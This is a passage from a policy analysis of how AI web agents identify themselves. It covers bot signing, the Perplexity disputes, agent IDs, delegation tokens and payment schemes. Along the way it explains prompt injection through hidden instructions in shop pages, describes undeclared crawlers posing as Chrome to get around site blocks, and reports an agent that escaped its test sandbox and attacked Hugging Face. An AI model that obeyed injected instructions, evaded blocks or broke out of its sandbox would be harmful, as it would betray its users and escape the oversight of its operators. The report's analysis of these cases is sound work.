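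(*s* − *r*)*V* > *c*

Suppose, with invented figures, that *V* is $1 million, *s* is 0.20 and *r* is 0.25. Signing reduces the value of access from $800,000 to $750,000, so the operator should not sign even if signing is free. If *s* rose to 0.30, signing would raise the value of access by $50,000, and the operator should sign if doing so costs less than that.

This is a version of the adoption condition for SAV. The lost access *sV* is the penalty for doing nothing, and *rV* corresponds to the customers a network may lose by filtering. The formula gives all sites equal value, so for an agent that mostly shops at a few large stores, it should include only those stores.

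The experiment by Chen and colleagues gives a rough idea of the real values. In it, 21% of popular sites refused requests that used the name ChatGPT-User without proof, while Anthropic's real fetcher retrieved 77% of the pages that sites had refused to an imitation of it. If the same proportion held for all the refusals, about 5% of the popular sites would still refuse an agent that had proved its identity. Whether signing benefits an agent depends on what it would do otherwise.

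| What the agent does if it doesn't sign | *s* | *r* | *s* − *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives its name without proof | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Passes for an ordinary browser | About 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

Signing seems to be worth up to 16% of the value of access for an agent that already identifies itself, but an agent that passes for a person using Chrome would lose by signing. The agents with the most reason to sign are therefore the ones that were already open about what they are. Wang and colleagues likewise point out in their study of browsing agents that a voluntary system can't help with agents that don't identify themselves.

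These estimates could be too high or too low. Anthropic's fetcher proved its identity by its address, and a site that checks addresses but not signatures would treat a signed agent on rented servers as an impostor. For such an agent, *r* could be close to 0.21, and signing would gain it almost nothing. The zero in the second row is too low, because Chen and colleagues counted only sites that had served an ordinary Chrome browser from the same connection, and they only fetched pages, whereas an agent that fills in forms is detected as automated more often.

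A small rise in *s* would change the result for the second kind of agent. At an *r* of 0.05, and ignoring the cost of signing, the agent benefits from signing when more than 5% of sites refuse it in its Chrome disguise. Sites can refuse only the agents they detect, so *s* is the share of sites that want to refuse undeclared agents multiplied by their chance of detecting one. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Cloudflare's commercial product detected one agent in seven. If we take this as a one-in-seven chance, about 35% of sites would have to try to refuse undeclared agents. If detection worked half the time, 10% would be enough. Better detection would therefore encourage signing as much as stricter policies would.

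Signing also protects an operator's reputation, a benefit the formula leaves out. Sites may block a well-known operator's agent because of what impostors did under its name, and a signature lets sites tell the two apart. Domain owners have the same reason to publish a DMARC policy, and address holders to sign their routes. For a company as well known as OpenAI or Google, this protection may be worth more than the extra access, but it is worth very little to an operator nobody has heard of.

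### Gatekeeping by delivery companies

Chen and colleagues found that a few intermediaries account for most refusals of named agents. If these companies refused unsigned agents by default, *s* could rise across much of the web at once, as the penalty for unauthenticated email did when Google and Microsoft changed their rules. Critics of Web Bot Auth worry about this power because the same companies would decide which signatures to accept.

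An early version of the charter, *DRAFT Charter*, stated that the design should not introduce new "choke points" around bot identity. Under the approved charter, the group need only take care "to avoid architectural bottlenecks". The approved charter leaves the question of how the design affects the web's openness to the best-practices document, which was due in August 2026.

The protocol doesn't require a gatekeeper, since any site can fetch a key and check a signature. Meunier, who works at Cloudflare, wrote into the draft that bots and sites should need no prior relationship. But for sites behind Cloudflare, the company counts an operator's traffic as verified only after the operator has registered its keys with Cloudflare, so the operator still needs a prior relationship with the company.

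Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in knowing which bot is visiting. On the day it began accepting signatures, it opened a trial of a service that charges AI crawlers for each page, which requires identifying them. Demand for such services may grow, since AI training's share of crawler requests rose from 22% in spring 2025 to 52% in June 2026, according to Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on*.

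Defenders of signing can reply that content delivery companies already decide which bots get through, using names and IP addresses. A signature at least lets an honest operator prove its identity without buying addresses. Akamai also lets each site decide how to treat a verified bot. Operators could publish their keys through lists that anyone can run. Cloudflare has proposed a format for these lists, which its staff have developed in the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (2026).

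These replies show that signing didn't create the gatekeepers, but not that it leaves their power unchanged. A content delivery company that blocks an agent by name today also blocks impostors using that name, so it can't be sure whom it has stopped. With signatures, it can admit one company's agent and refuse a competitor's without mistakes, on every site that accepts its defaults.

### The burden on small developers

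In Montréal, Daniel Gillmor argued that if the contest between sites and disguised bots continues despite Web Bot Auth, the protocol's main effect may be "a fast lane for well-resourced providers". Alissa Cooper expected commercial companies to cope and wanted the group to focus on well-intentioned independent developers with little money.

Signing requests takes modest technical work. A developer has to publish a small file of keys, sign each request and replace the keys from time to time, and free signing software exists in several programming languages. *Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth* (Singh, 2026) proposes that other parties host the key files, which would remove part of this work. Meunier told the Montréal meeting that he wanted bots to get fair access to the internet, and his draft presents signing as a cheaper alternative to dedicated addresses.

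Agent operators can get a key more easily than they can get sites to recognize them. A site that receives a valid signature from a domain it has never seen has no more reason to trust the visitor than before. Mark Nottingham, who supports the work, warned in Montréal that bots build up reputations over time, which could concentrate traffic in a few established bots. John Levine compared the problem to spam and noted that email reputation is still imperfect after three decades. Small agent operators could easily end up as distrusted as people who run their own mail servers.

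Cooper also asked whether sites care about a bot's identity at all, or only use it as a stand-in for the bot's behaviour. A site concerned about bots that request thousands of pages a minute could limit the rate for everyone, and a small developer with a well-behaved bot would then need no reputation. But a bot can spread its requests over many addresses, so the site needs a way to recognise requests from the same sender in order to apply the limit.

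### Anonymity and the price-checking bot

Eric Rescorla told the Montréal meeting that the internet is for users and that he didn't want to kill anonymous browsing. Gillmor gave the example, which others found compelling, of a consumer group such as Consumer Reports that wants to know what prices a shop shows to anonymous visitors. If the group's bot has to identify itself, the shop can block it or show it a better price than customers get.

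Meunier and Major answer that signing is optional, and that an agent that doesn't want to identify itself should use something else. This is fair while most sites admit unsigned visitors. But the conditions that would make signing spread would also make it less optional, because when *s* is high, unsigned agents lose access to many sites.

Rescorla has since offered an alternative with Richard Barnes of Cisco. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, describe a system in which a site learns that some trusted party has approved a bot, but not which bot it is:

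1. The bot registers with an "anchor", an organisation that checks whether it meets a published policy. The anchor might require a registered company or a payment of $100. It then gives the bot a signed endorsement.
2. On its first visit to a site, the bot uses a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The bot proves that it has an endorsement from the anchor and has not already used it at this site in the current period.
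3. The site, or a service working for it, gives the bot a credential for a limited number of requests.

The site can thus limit how much each bot takes, but it can't link a bot's visits to each other, block a particular bot or investigate what it did. Rescorla and Barnes accept losing these abilities in exchange for anonymity. They also warn that if registration is cheap, one bot can obtain many credentials and exceed its limit.

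The system would only partly solve the consumer group's problem. A shop couldn't refuse the group's bot without refusing every bot from the same anchor, but it could still show all authenticated bots one price and people another. Rescorla and Barnes list separate content for bots among the uses their system supports. To see what an anonymous customer sees, the group would still need a bot that looks like one.

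Anonymous credentials don't remove the gatekeepers either. Bots would benefit from having only a few widely accepted anchors to approve them, and Rescorla and Barnes suggest that a large content delivery company might run its own. That company could refuse to approve a bot, although it couldn't track the bots it approved from site to site.

The two camps are closer than the Montréal argument suggests. Meunier co-wrote the design that Rescorla and Barnes build on. The agenda for the group's July meeting (IETF, 2026) gave each proposal 40 minutes, and about six weeks later the group adopted the one that names the signer.

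## Agents that browse as ordinary users, and the Perplexity disputes

A website can't assume that an unsigned request comes from an agent, because people's browsers don't sign their requests either. Gmail could refuse unauthenticated mail because legitimate mail servers can authenticate, but an online shop that refused every unsigned request would turn away nearly all its customers.

The shop therefore has to look for other signs of agents among its unsigned visitors, such as how they type or move the mouse, and it will make mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that agents make 2% of a million unsigned visits, and that the shop's detector flags 90% of visits by agents and 1% of visits by people. It flags 18,000 visits by agents and 9,800 by people, so more than a third of the flagged visits are by people. The shop can give flagged visitors a test instead of refusing them, but some customers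 will leave when they see it.

Browsers could prove to each site which software they are, so sites would no longer have to guess. A blogger who used to work at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, objects in Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* that sites could then stop people from using the software they prefer.

Without such proof, sites and agent operators are left to argue about who was visiting and in what capacity. Perplexity, best known for its AI search engine, has had two such disputes. Cloudflare accused it of disguising some of the visits it makes to collect web pages, and Amazon sued it over a browser that runs on the customer's computer.

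### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

Perplexity has two declared bots, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. In August 2025, Corral, Singhal and colleagues reported in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* that Cloudflare customers who had blocked both bots found that Perplexity could still access their pages.

To test whether Perplexity respected blocks, Cloudflare's staff bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed. They used robots.txt to tell all bots to stay away, and also blocked Perplexity's two declared bots. When they asked Perplexity about the sites, it gave details of their content. They found that after a declared bot was blocked, further requests came from addresses outside Perplexity's published range and identified themselves as coming from an ordinary Chrome browser.

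ChatGPT behaved differently in the same test. Its fetcher read the robots.txt rule against crawling and stopped. When Cloudflare's staff removed the rule and showed the fetcher a block page instead, it stopped again, and no other visitor requested the content afterward. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking Perplexity's undeclared requests.

Perplexity mainly disputed the numbers. Corral and colleagues at Cloudflare had estimated 3 to 6 million undeclared requests a day, on top of 20 to 25 million declared ones. According to TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*, Perplexity answered that this traffic came from BrowserBase, a company that runs browsers in the cloud for many customers. Perplexity said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase. The low end of Cloudflare's estimate for undeclared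 requests is more than 65 times that.

The test on new domains is the strongest evidence in the dispute. Hardly anyone else could have known the sites existed, and Perplexity described their contents. Perplexity's reply about BrowserBase doesn't explain this, since a company that fetches a page through a hired browser is still fetching it. The daily total is much less certain. Cloudflare says only that it recognised the traffic through machine learning and network signals, and if those signals identify BrowserBase's browsers in general, the total includes requests made for other companies.

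Perplexity also argued that its visits are "user-driven", meaning that it fetches a page because somebody has just asked a question, whereas a crawler collects millions of pages in advance. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* quotes the company's view that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" and so needn't obey robots.txt. The distinction is real, and a site might reasonably welcome one kind of visit and refuse the other. But the owner of the sites in the test had refused visits made for users too, by also blocking Perplexity-User, the name Perplexity gives to those visits.

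Browserbase wants agents to identify themselves, but its *Billions of agents, one internet* says they will do so only if they "aren't going to be indiscriminately harmed" for it. The signing condition involves the same calculation.

### How Comet shops on Amazon

Comet is a web browser that Perplexity released in 2025. It works like Chrome but has an optional AI assistant that can carry out tasks on websites. Lawyers for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, explained how it works in a brief supporting Perplexity, which Mozilla and others joined. As McSherry, Noble and Crocker (2026), in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, describe it, a purchase involves three systems:

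1. The browser, on the user's computer, requests a page from Amazon. If the user has logged in, it also sends the cookie (a stored code) by which Amazon recognises the account.
2. The assistant, inside the browser, reads the page. It sends the user's instructions and information about the page to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers work out what to do next and send instructions back, which the assistant carries out in the browser.

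Amazon receives requests only from the user's computer, and the user's password never goes to Perplexity. The browser sends the same User-Agent string as Chrome, so Amazon cannot tell the assistant from its user by IP address or by that string.

In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba (2025) gives the company's account of what led to the lawsuit. In November 2024 Perplexity was buying goods for customers through a few Amazon accounts of its own, and it agreed to stop. In August 2025 Amazon noticed Comet's assistant in its store and asked Perplexity to identify it. Perplexity refused, and Amazon blocked the assistant. Kaba writes that Perplexity released a version that got around the block within 24 hours. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly changed the user-agent string in response to the block.

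Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In its public statement, Amazon compared Comet to food delivery apps, which "operate openly" and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Perplexity compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has accessed the shop's site. The delivery comparison suits the 2024 service, which bought things through Perplexity's own accounts. Comet works in the customer's account on the customer's computer, so it is more like a browser, though Safari doesn't choose what to buy.

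### The 2026 court orders

In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order meant to apply while the case continues. Search Engine Journal reported that the injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and required the company to destroy data it had collected through Comet. Chesney found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". On that reading, customers can't let an agent into their own accounts unless Amazon also agrees.

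The injunction never took effect. The Ninth Circuit appeals court put it on hold the day it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), and a three-judge panel threw it out on August 4.

In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), Judge Milan Smith, writing for the panel, based the decision on the word "accesses". The CFAA punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and accessing a computer means entering it. Because the assistant is a tool and not a person, the question was whether Perplexity used it to enter Amazon's computers. Smith concluded that the user enters them with the assistant's help, and that Perplexity does not enter them merely by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions.

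Amazon had relied on a 2016 case in which the same court held Power Ventures liable. Power had caused messages to go out through its users' Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop. Smith answered that the court had assumed Power accessed Facebook's computers and had focused on whether it had permission.

Smith gave two further reasons for reading the law narrowly. The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, so courts resolve its ambiguities against liability. And if Perplexity were accessing Amazon illegally, the customers who asked it to shop might be guilty of helping.

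Amazon asked the court to reconsider and complained that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" on which agents enter their systems (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). A software industry association backed the petition, arguing that the panel had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control over the assistant (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court rejected the petition on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), so the panel's ruling stands and the lawsuit returns to Chesney's court.

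The ruling does not give agents a general right to browse without identifying themselves. Smith left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, and whether evidence of closer control over the assistant would change the result. Amazon can also still regulate agents through its terms of service with users. But enforcing those terms means punishing customers, and a shop is reluctant to do that, much as a network operator is reluctant to drop a customer's packets.

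The reasoning may not protect agents that run on their operator's servers, such as ChatGPT's agent and Meta's Muse, because the operator's own computers contact the site. If courts adopt this distinction, operators will have a legal reason to move their agents onto users' computers, where they are hardest for sites to detect.

### The argument for browsing as the user

People have always been able to choose the software they use to view websites. They block advertisements, translate pages and use screen readers without asking the site's operator. The Educated Guesswork post treats an AI assistant as another such tool. Executives have long had assistants to do their clerical work, and software could give many more people that help.

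On this view, Amazon's demand has implications well beyond AI. If a site's terms can require a browser to disclose its assistant so that the site can block it, they could also require the browser to disclose an ad blocker, and the site could sue the browser's maker if it didn't.

Sending Chrome's user-agent string is only mildly deceptive by the standards of the web. Vivaldi and Brave, which are built on the same base as Chrome, often send its string too, because sites often switch off features for browsers they don't recognise. Chrome's own string contains the names of parts of Firefox and Safari for similar historical reasons.

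Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep agents out. Sellers pay to have their products appear high in its search results, and an agent can ignore those placements. Perplexity accused Amazon of prioritizing "serving you ads, sponsored results" and upselling (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Amazon launched its own shopping agents in 2025, so a rule that lets it refuse agents also lets it refuse competitors. McSherry and colleagues warn against giving companies "veto power" over how the public uses information on their sites. Anyone can read most of the information on Amazon's site without logging in.

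### The site's case for knowing

Agents can be tricked in ways that people can't. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI model will read, and the model may follow them as if they came from its user. A marketplace seller, for example, could hide an instruction in a product photo for visiting agents to choose that product. The Educated Guesswork post, which otherwise sides with Perplexity, concedes that browser makers find this hard to prevent, because the agent has to read the shop's pages to do its job. A shop that knew an agent was visiting could screen those pages more carefully or ask the customer to confirm an unusual order.

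The second argument is that an agentic browser may not be acting for its user. A request from the customer's computer normally reflects the customer's wishes, but the company behind the browser could instruct it to fetch pages for the company's own purposes, without any user asking. The post raises this possibility without accusing Perplexity of it. The shop would see the same address, cookie and string whoever gave the instruction. This weakens the claim that an agent is simply its user, because only the agent's operator can check it.

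Kaba adds that openness lets a shop and an agent's developer sort out problems together. Kaba also says that Comet serves customers badly, for example because it may miss the best price and doesn't offer to add an item to a delivery already on its way. The complaint about service is the weakest, since customers who dislike the results can stop using Comet.

Amazon's evidence on security was also thin. Its expert listed several risks, but only one involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. Perplexity said the expert had been unable to fully reproduce them. Smith found that the potential harms didn't weigh in favour of an injunction.

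The security argument is much stronger for placing orders and changing account details than for reading public product pages. An agent that identified itself only at checkout would address most of that concern. Even this is hard to agree on, because the same disclosure lets the shop refuse the order. Smith describes the missing string as the core of the dispute, and notes that it would have let Amazon block the assistant. Perplexity would have far less reason to object if shops had to serve agents that identified themselves, but Amazon insists on both the disclosure and the right to refuse.

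### What agent companies disclose

The Index is the broadest survey of these practices. Its researchers examined 30 widely used agents, as they stood at the end of 2025.

| Finding | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is AI | 21 |
| No clear statement about robots.txt, tests for bots, or how the agent gets access to sites | 16 |
| Stable User-Agent string and address ranges published for sites to check | 7 |
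| Chrome-like string combined with home or local addresses | 6 |
| Cryptographic signature on requests | 1 |

Some companies advertise that their agents resemble people. Browser Use, for example, promotes an agent that gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human". Companies that sell agent-building tools to businesses generally leave disclosure to the business that deploys the agent.

The researchers compiled these counts by reading public material and writing to the developers, without testing any agent. Where they found nothing about disclosure, they recorded that, so some of the 21 may disclose more than their documentation suggests. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four companies sent substantive comments.

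The figure of 21 also combines disclosure to an agent's users with disclosure to third parties such as websites. In addition, 13 of the 30 agents are business platforms, some of which work mainly inside a company's own systems. The figures on strings and addresses are better evidence of what a website sees.

### Counting undeclared agents

Researchers can test agents by sending them to a website the researchers control, much as Spoofer tests networks. Wang and colleagues tested seven agents this way, and Fayolle tested six. Cloudflare tested Perplexity similarly, using new domains.

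Such tests are good evidence about the agents they include, but they cover only agents that somebody thought to test, just as Spoofer covers only networks where volunteers run it. They also go out of date quickly. Corral and colleagues expected the behaviour they described to change as soon as they published. Spoofer keeps its results current by testing continually, and a public project could do the same for agents at modest cost by running each new version of the main ones against a test site and publishing the results.

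That still wouldn't show how much of the web's traffic comes from undeclared agents. To estimate this, someone has to classify real visitors without knowing which ones are agents. The companies best placed to do that handle traffic for many sites, and several of them, including Cloudflare, sell protection against bots.

Their totals depend heavily on error rates. Let *p* be the true share of visits made by undeclared agents, *t* the share of those visits that the detector flags, and *f* the share of people's visits that it flags by mistake. The share it flags overall is

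*m* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*

In the shop example, *p* is 2%, *t* is 90% and *f* is 1%, so *m* is 2.78%. A company that reported every flagged visit as an agent would overstate the share of agent visits by 39%. If no agents visited at all, it would still report 1%. With the same *p* and *f*, but a detector that catches only one agent in seven, as Cloudflare's product did in Wang and colleagues' tests, *m* is about 1.27%, well below the true 2%.

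A company that knows *t* and *f* can correct for them, since *p* = (*m* − *f*)/(*t* − *f*). But it can measure *t* only on agents it already knows about. The agents that imitate people best are the least likely to be in its sample, so it will tend to overestimate *t*.

In their post, Corral and colleagues say that Cloudflare's system scored as a bot all the undeclared Perplexity activity they observed, and that customers who block bots were "already protected". They probably would not have observed any activity that Cloudflare had mistaken for a person's, so the claim doesn't show how much the system misses. Cloudflare sells bot protection, so it gains from persuading customers that undeclared bots are common and that its product catches them. Perplexity, which put its own share at under 45,000 requests a day, had an interest in a low figure.

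An estimate from such a company is more trustworthy if it includes error rates for both people and agents, measured on visitors whose identity the testers knew. A rise over time is meaningful only if the detector stayed the same, because a better detector finds more agents even when their number hasn't changed. Even when the total is correct, agents can be attributed to the wrong company, because a cloud browser service may send requests for hundreds of customers through the same machines.

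## Agent IDs that name a responsible person or company

A shop that has verified whose agent placed an order may still not know who should pay if the order is wrong. The customer may have asked for the wrong thing, the agent may have misunderstood the request, or a malicious web page may have hijacked the agent. Since 2024, researchers and companies have proposed IDs that can be traced to a person or company responsible for what an agent does.

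### Where the idea came from

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each *instance* of an AI system, which is roughly one user's session with it. Two people's sessions with the same assistant would have different IDs, so a site could block one that malfunctioned without blocking the other.

Each ID would contain a unique identifier and some information about the instance. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with the system's documentation, a record of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or were created by it. They would add the user's identity only where the stakes are high, for example when a company's AI system controls critical infrastructure.

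The links between instances matter because one agent can start others. Suppose a fraudster's agent creates several sub-agents, perhaps at different AI companies, to make scam calls through a phone service. The phone service records each sub-agent's ID with the call. When victims complain, the police follow the links back to the original agent and use the AI company's logs to identify the fraudster. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably also identify the fraudster through IP addresses, though more slowly, and that the fraudster could pick AI companies that don't issue IDs. To prevent that, the phone service would have to refuse agents without IDs.

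*Infrastructure for AI Agents*, a follow-up by Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), deals more directly with responsibility. It describes identity binding, which means verifying the identity of a person or company and then tying it to an agent or to particular actions. The paper compares this to a licence plate, which can be traced to a car's driver through a registry. The person behind the ID need not bear all the blame, since an employer or an insurer might also be responsible for the agent.

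### One purchase through two agents

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for a shop to check who authorised an agent and what they authorised it to do. The design extends OpenID Connect, a protocol that lets people log in to one website with their account at another, such as Google. The company that vouches for the account is called the OpenID provider.

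Suppose a customer wants running shoes for at most $120. The customer's shopping agent chooses a pair, and another company's agent handles the checkout.

1. The customer logs in to the OpenID provider, which issues a signed token identifying the customer.
2. The customer registers the shopping agent with the provider. A second token describes the agent and can include its ID and its limitations.
3. The customer signs a third token, the delegation token, which refers to the other two. It authorises the shopping agent to spend up to $120 on running shoes, and it expires at midnight.
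4. The shopping agent passes the checkout and the customer's limits to the second agent. The second agent restates the limits as precise rules, and the customer or the shopping agent approves and records them.
5. The shop verifies the tokens with the provider and checks that the order is within the limits.

The handover in step 4 is the weakest point. South and colleagues describe it as an exchange of rules and approvals, but the shop needs proof that the agent at its checkout is acting under a permission the customer gave to a different agent. The shopping agent could sign another token for the second agent, with limits no wider than its own. But if it gave two checkout agents $120 each, they could spend $240 at two shops, and neither shop would notice. Someone has to keep a running total, which a card company can do more easily than a shop. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, reports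 that the US standards agency NIST also considers longer chains of agents an open question.

Some limits, such as "comfortable", are hard to write as rules that a computer can enforce as precisely as a ceiling of $120. South and colleagues recommend that an AI model translate the customer's wishes into strict rules about which accounts, files and websites the agent may use, and that the customer then approve those rules. They concede that customers may miss mistakes in the translation, and that people who get too many approval requests tend to accept them without checking properly.

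### What the law already covers

Under apparent authority, a doctrine in the law governing people who act for others, a customer can be liable for an unauthorised act if a reasonable outsider would think the customer had authorised it. South and colleagues argue that delegation tokens would reduce the need to rely on appearances. A shop that could read the $120 limit and still sold the agent a $400 pair could hardly claim to have been misled. The token therefore protects the customer too, a private benefit that outbound SAV doesn't offer to networks.

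Companies can't easily avoid liability by blaming their software. Air Canada lost a case in which it argued that it wasn't liable for information its chatbot gave to the public. It is less clear how courts will treat an agent that misreads a valid instruction from its user. South and colleagues note that agency law relies on ideas such as intent and consent, which are hard to apply to software.

### The card networks' schemes

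Card networks are further along because they already have rules for disputed payments and can refuse payments that don't follow their rules. According to CardRates, Mastercard registers and verifies agents before they can make payments under its Agent Pay scheme, which uses digital tokens to protect card details and track agents' purchases. Visa has its own Trusted Agent Protocol. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that the two companies are working with Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol.

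In September 2026 Mastercard launched a virtual card that people can give to an agent. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that cardholders can cap the agent's spending, restrict it to certain retailers or require approval before checkout. A record called Verifiable Intent shows who authorised the agent and what it was allowed to buy, much as a delegation token does.

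A record of the user's instructions doesn't settle who pays when an agent ignores them. Sataua put that question to Mastercard, which pointed back to Verifiable Intent and didn't name a responsible party. American Express has gone further and committed to back purchases by registered agents, according to PYMNTS's *Payment Networks Ready Infrastructure for Agentic Commerce at Scale*. At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports. This would make the companies best able to prevent such mistakes pay for them, and give those companies a strong reason to keep good records of what users asked for.

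On the open web, there are no comparable arrangements.

| | Payment by a registered agent | Browsing the open web |
|---|---|---|
| Who admits the agent | The card network, after registration | Each site, often without knowing it is an agent |
| Proof of the user's instructions | A record such as Verifiable Intent | Usually none |
| Who bears a loss | Card rules cover many disputes, but not clearly an agent that exceeds its instructions | General law, if the victim can find someone to sue |

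The schemes had barely started a year ago. Digital Transactions' *Visa Predicts Agentic Commerce Will Be Mainstream in 2026* reports that Visa and its partners had completed "hundreds" of purchases by agents, and that Visa expected millions of consumers to use agents for holiday purchases by the end of 2026. Nobody seems to have published a count that would test this prediction. ATXP, which sells payment tools for agents, explains in *Agentic Commerce Statistics 2026* that payment systems generally don't distinguish agents' purchases from people's. The networks could count purchases made with their own agent tokens, but not those where an agent enters its user's ordinary card number.

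Demand also looks weak. In a survey commissioned by the payments company ACI Worldwide, only 7% of US and British fashion shoppers would let an AI assistant buy things without their approval, even under conditions set in advance. Mastercard's *Encoding trust & control in the agentic world* reports that one in ten consumers would let an agent complete a purchase by itself. Both companies would benefit from more purchases by agents, so they had little reason to understate the figures.

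The schemes don't force anyone to register, because agents can still use ordinary card numbers. But they can offer better protection to customers whose agents register. Network operators sign their routes for a similar reason, and route signing spread much faster than SAV.

### NIST and other public bodies

On February 5, 2026, NIST released *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) as a draft for comment. The paper proposes a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to AI agents. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the project covers agents that businesses use in their own systems and aims to produce a practical guide based on commercial products. It leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, which worry website operators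 most.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a talk on next steps. In one response, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, warned that the identity systems agents would rely on are still maturing. NIST argued in an August blog post that many of the problems are decades old, and published another post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), in October. Companies are free to ignore all of this advice.

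The US government doesn't yet have a common ID system for its own agents. Doug Cossa, an intelligence official, called for one in August, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). In Europe, the AI Act includes a duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system. Chan and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that people may still not know which system it is or who is responsible for it. In 2025, they suggested that the notice could include an ID.

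Standards bodies are still working out what an ID should identify. At the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, participants discussed whether existing login protocols distinguish clearly enough between a piece of software and one running copy of it. Flanagan (2026), who took part, adds in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that a service may not need to identify an agent at all if it can verify that the agent has permission.

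### Models that anyone can run

An AI company can attach IDs to the agents on its own servers, but it can't do so for someone who downloads an openly released model and runs it at home. South and colleagues say such a person could still use their system. In 2024, Chan and colleagues suggested a free service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which automatically issues the certificates that websites use for encryption. Such a service would help honest users, who might otherwise lose access to sites that require IDs. A dishonest user could run the model without an ID, which would have consequences only if the sites and services that agents need refused agents without one.

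Investigators might also trace an agent that has no ID. In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its tests, but the attack traffic provided no standard way to connect the two. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for such cases. An investigator puts a distinctive string, such as an invented reference number, into something the agent will read. If the agent runs on an AI company's hosted model, the string will appear in the company's logs alongside the customer's account, and the company can find it by searching a narrow period.

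An operator who expects this can filter out odd strings. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use clues that the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of topic and tone in a phone call. They report near-perfect detection when nobody tries to evade it, and good results when someone does.

Like call tracing, this method uses records that companies already hold, so agents don't have to disclose anything in advance. But the investigator has to reach the agent while it is still active, and the AI company has to keep logs and cooperate. The method doesn't work if the operator runs the model on its own machines. Openly released models are therefore a gap in both approaches, which will matter more as they become more capable.

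### Stolen and borrowed IDs

A thief who steals an agent's ID can act in its owner's name. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that investigators who rely too heavily on IDs could accuse innocent people, and they advised against treating an ID as conclusive evidence. Security products made a similar mistake when they blocked the banks whose addresses someone had forged. A delegation token can limit the damage from theft by expiring soon, covering only small purchases, and letting the user revoke it.

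Renting is harder to prevent because the owner agrees to it. Someone with a clean record could lend an ID for a fee, or use it to buy goods for someone else, as adults sometimes buy alcohol for minors. Chan and colleagues expect some owners to refuse for fear of lasting damage to the ID's reputation. This fear may deter people who need the ID for their own business, but not someone who registered it to rent it out.

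In a prompt injection attack, the ID, the user and the permission can all be genuine even though the instruction comes from an attacker. The agent's tokens then show that the user authorised it, and the user may get the blame. Strict limits on what the agent can spend or open are a better defence against this than more identification.

### Foreign operators and shell companies

Chocron and colleagues mention a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on about thirty targets. An AI company that identifies the account behind such a campaign can close the account, wherever the operators are. A victim who learns the operators' names still has little hope of compensation if the operators live in a country that won't enforce the claim. Across borders, IDs are therefore more useful for cutting off an agent than for getting compensation. Sites could refuse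 IDs from issuers in countries that don't cooperate, but this would also turn away honest users there.

An ID can also lead to a company that exists only on paper. Let *a* be the chance that a victim identifies the operator and wins compensation, *D* the damage, and *W* the assets a court could seize. The operator can expect to pay

*a* × min(*D*, *W*)

As an invented example, suppose an agent causes $100,000 of damage and IDs raise *a* from 5% to 80%. For an established company that could pay in full, the expected cost rises from $5,000 to $80,000. For a shell company with $1,000 in the bank, it rises from $50 to $800, which is unlikely to deter anyone.

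Checking the company's registration more thoroughly wouldn't change this, because a registered company can still have no assets. Sites or payment networks could instead require a deposit or insurance, which would raise *W*. Chan and colleagues (2025) mention insurers among the parties an ID could name. An insurer would also have a reason to investigate the operator before covering it.

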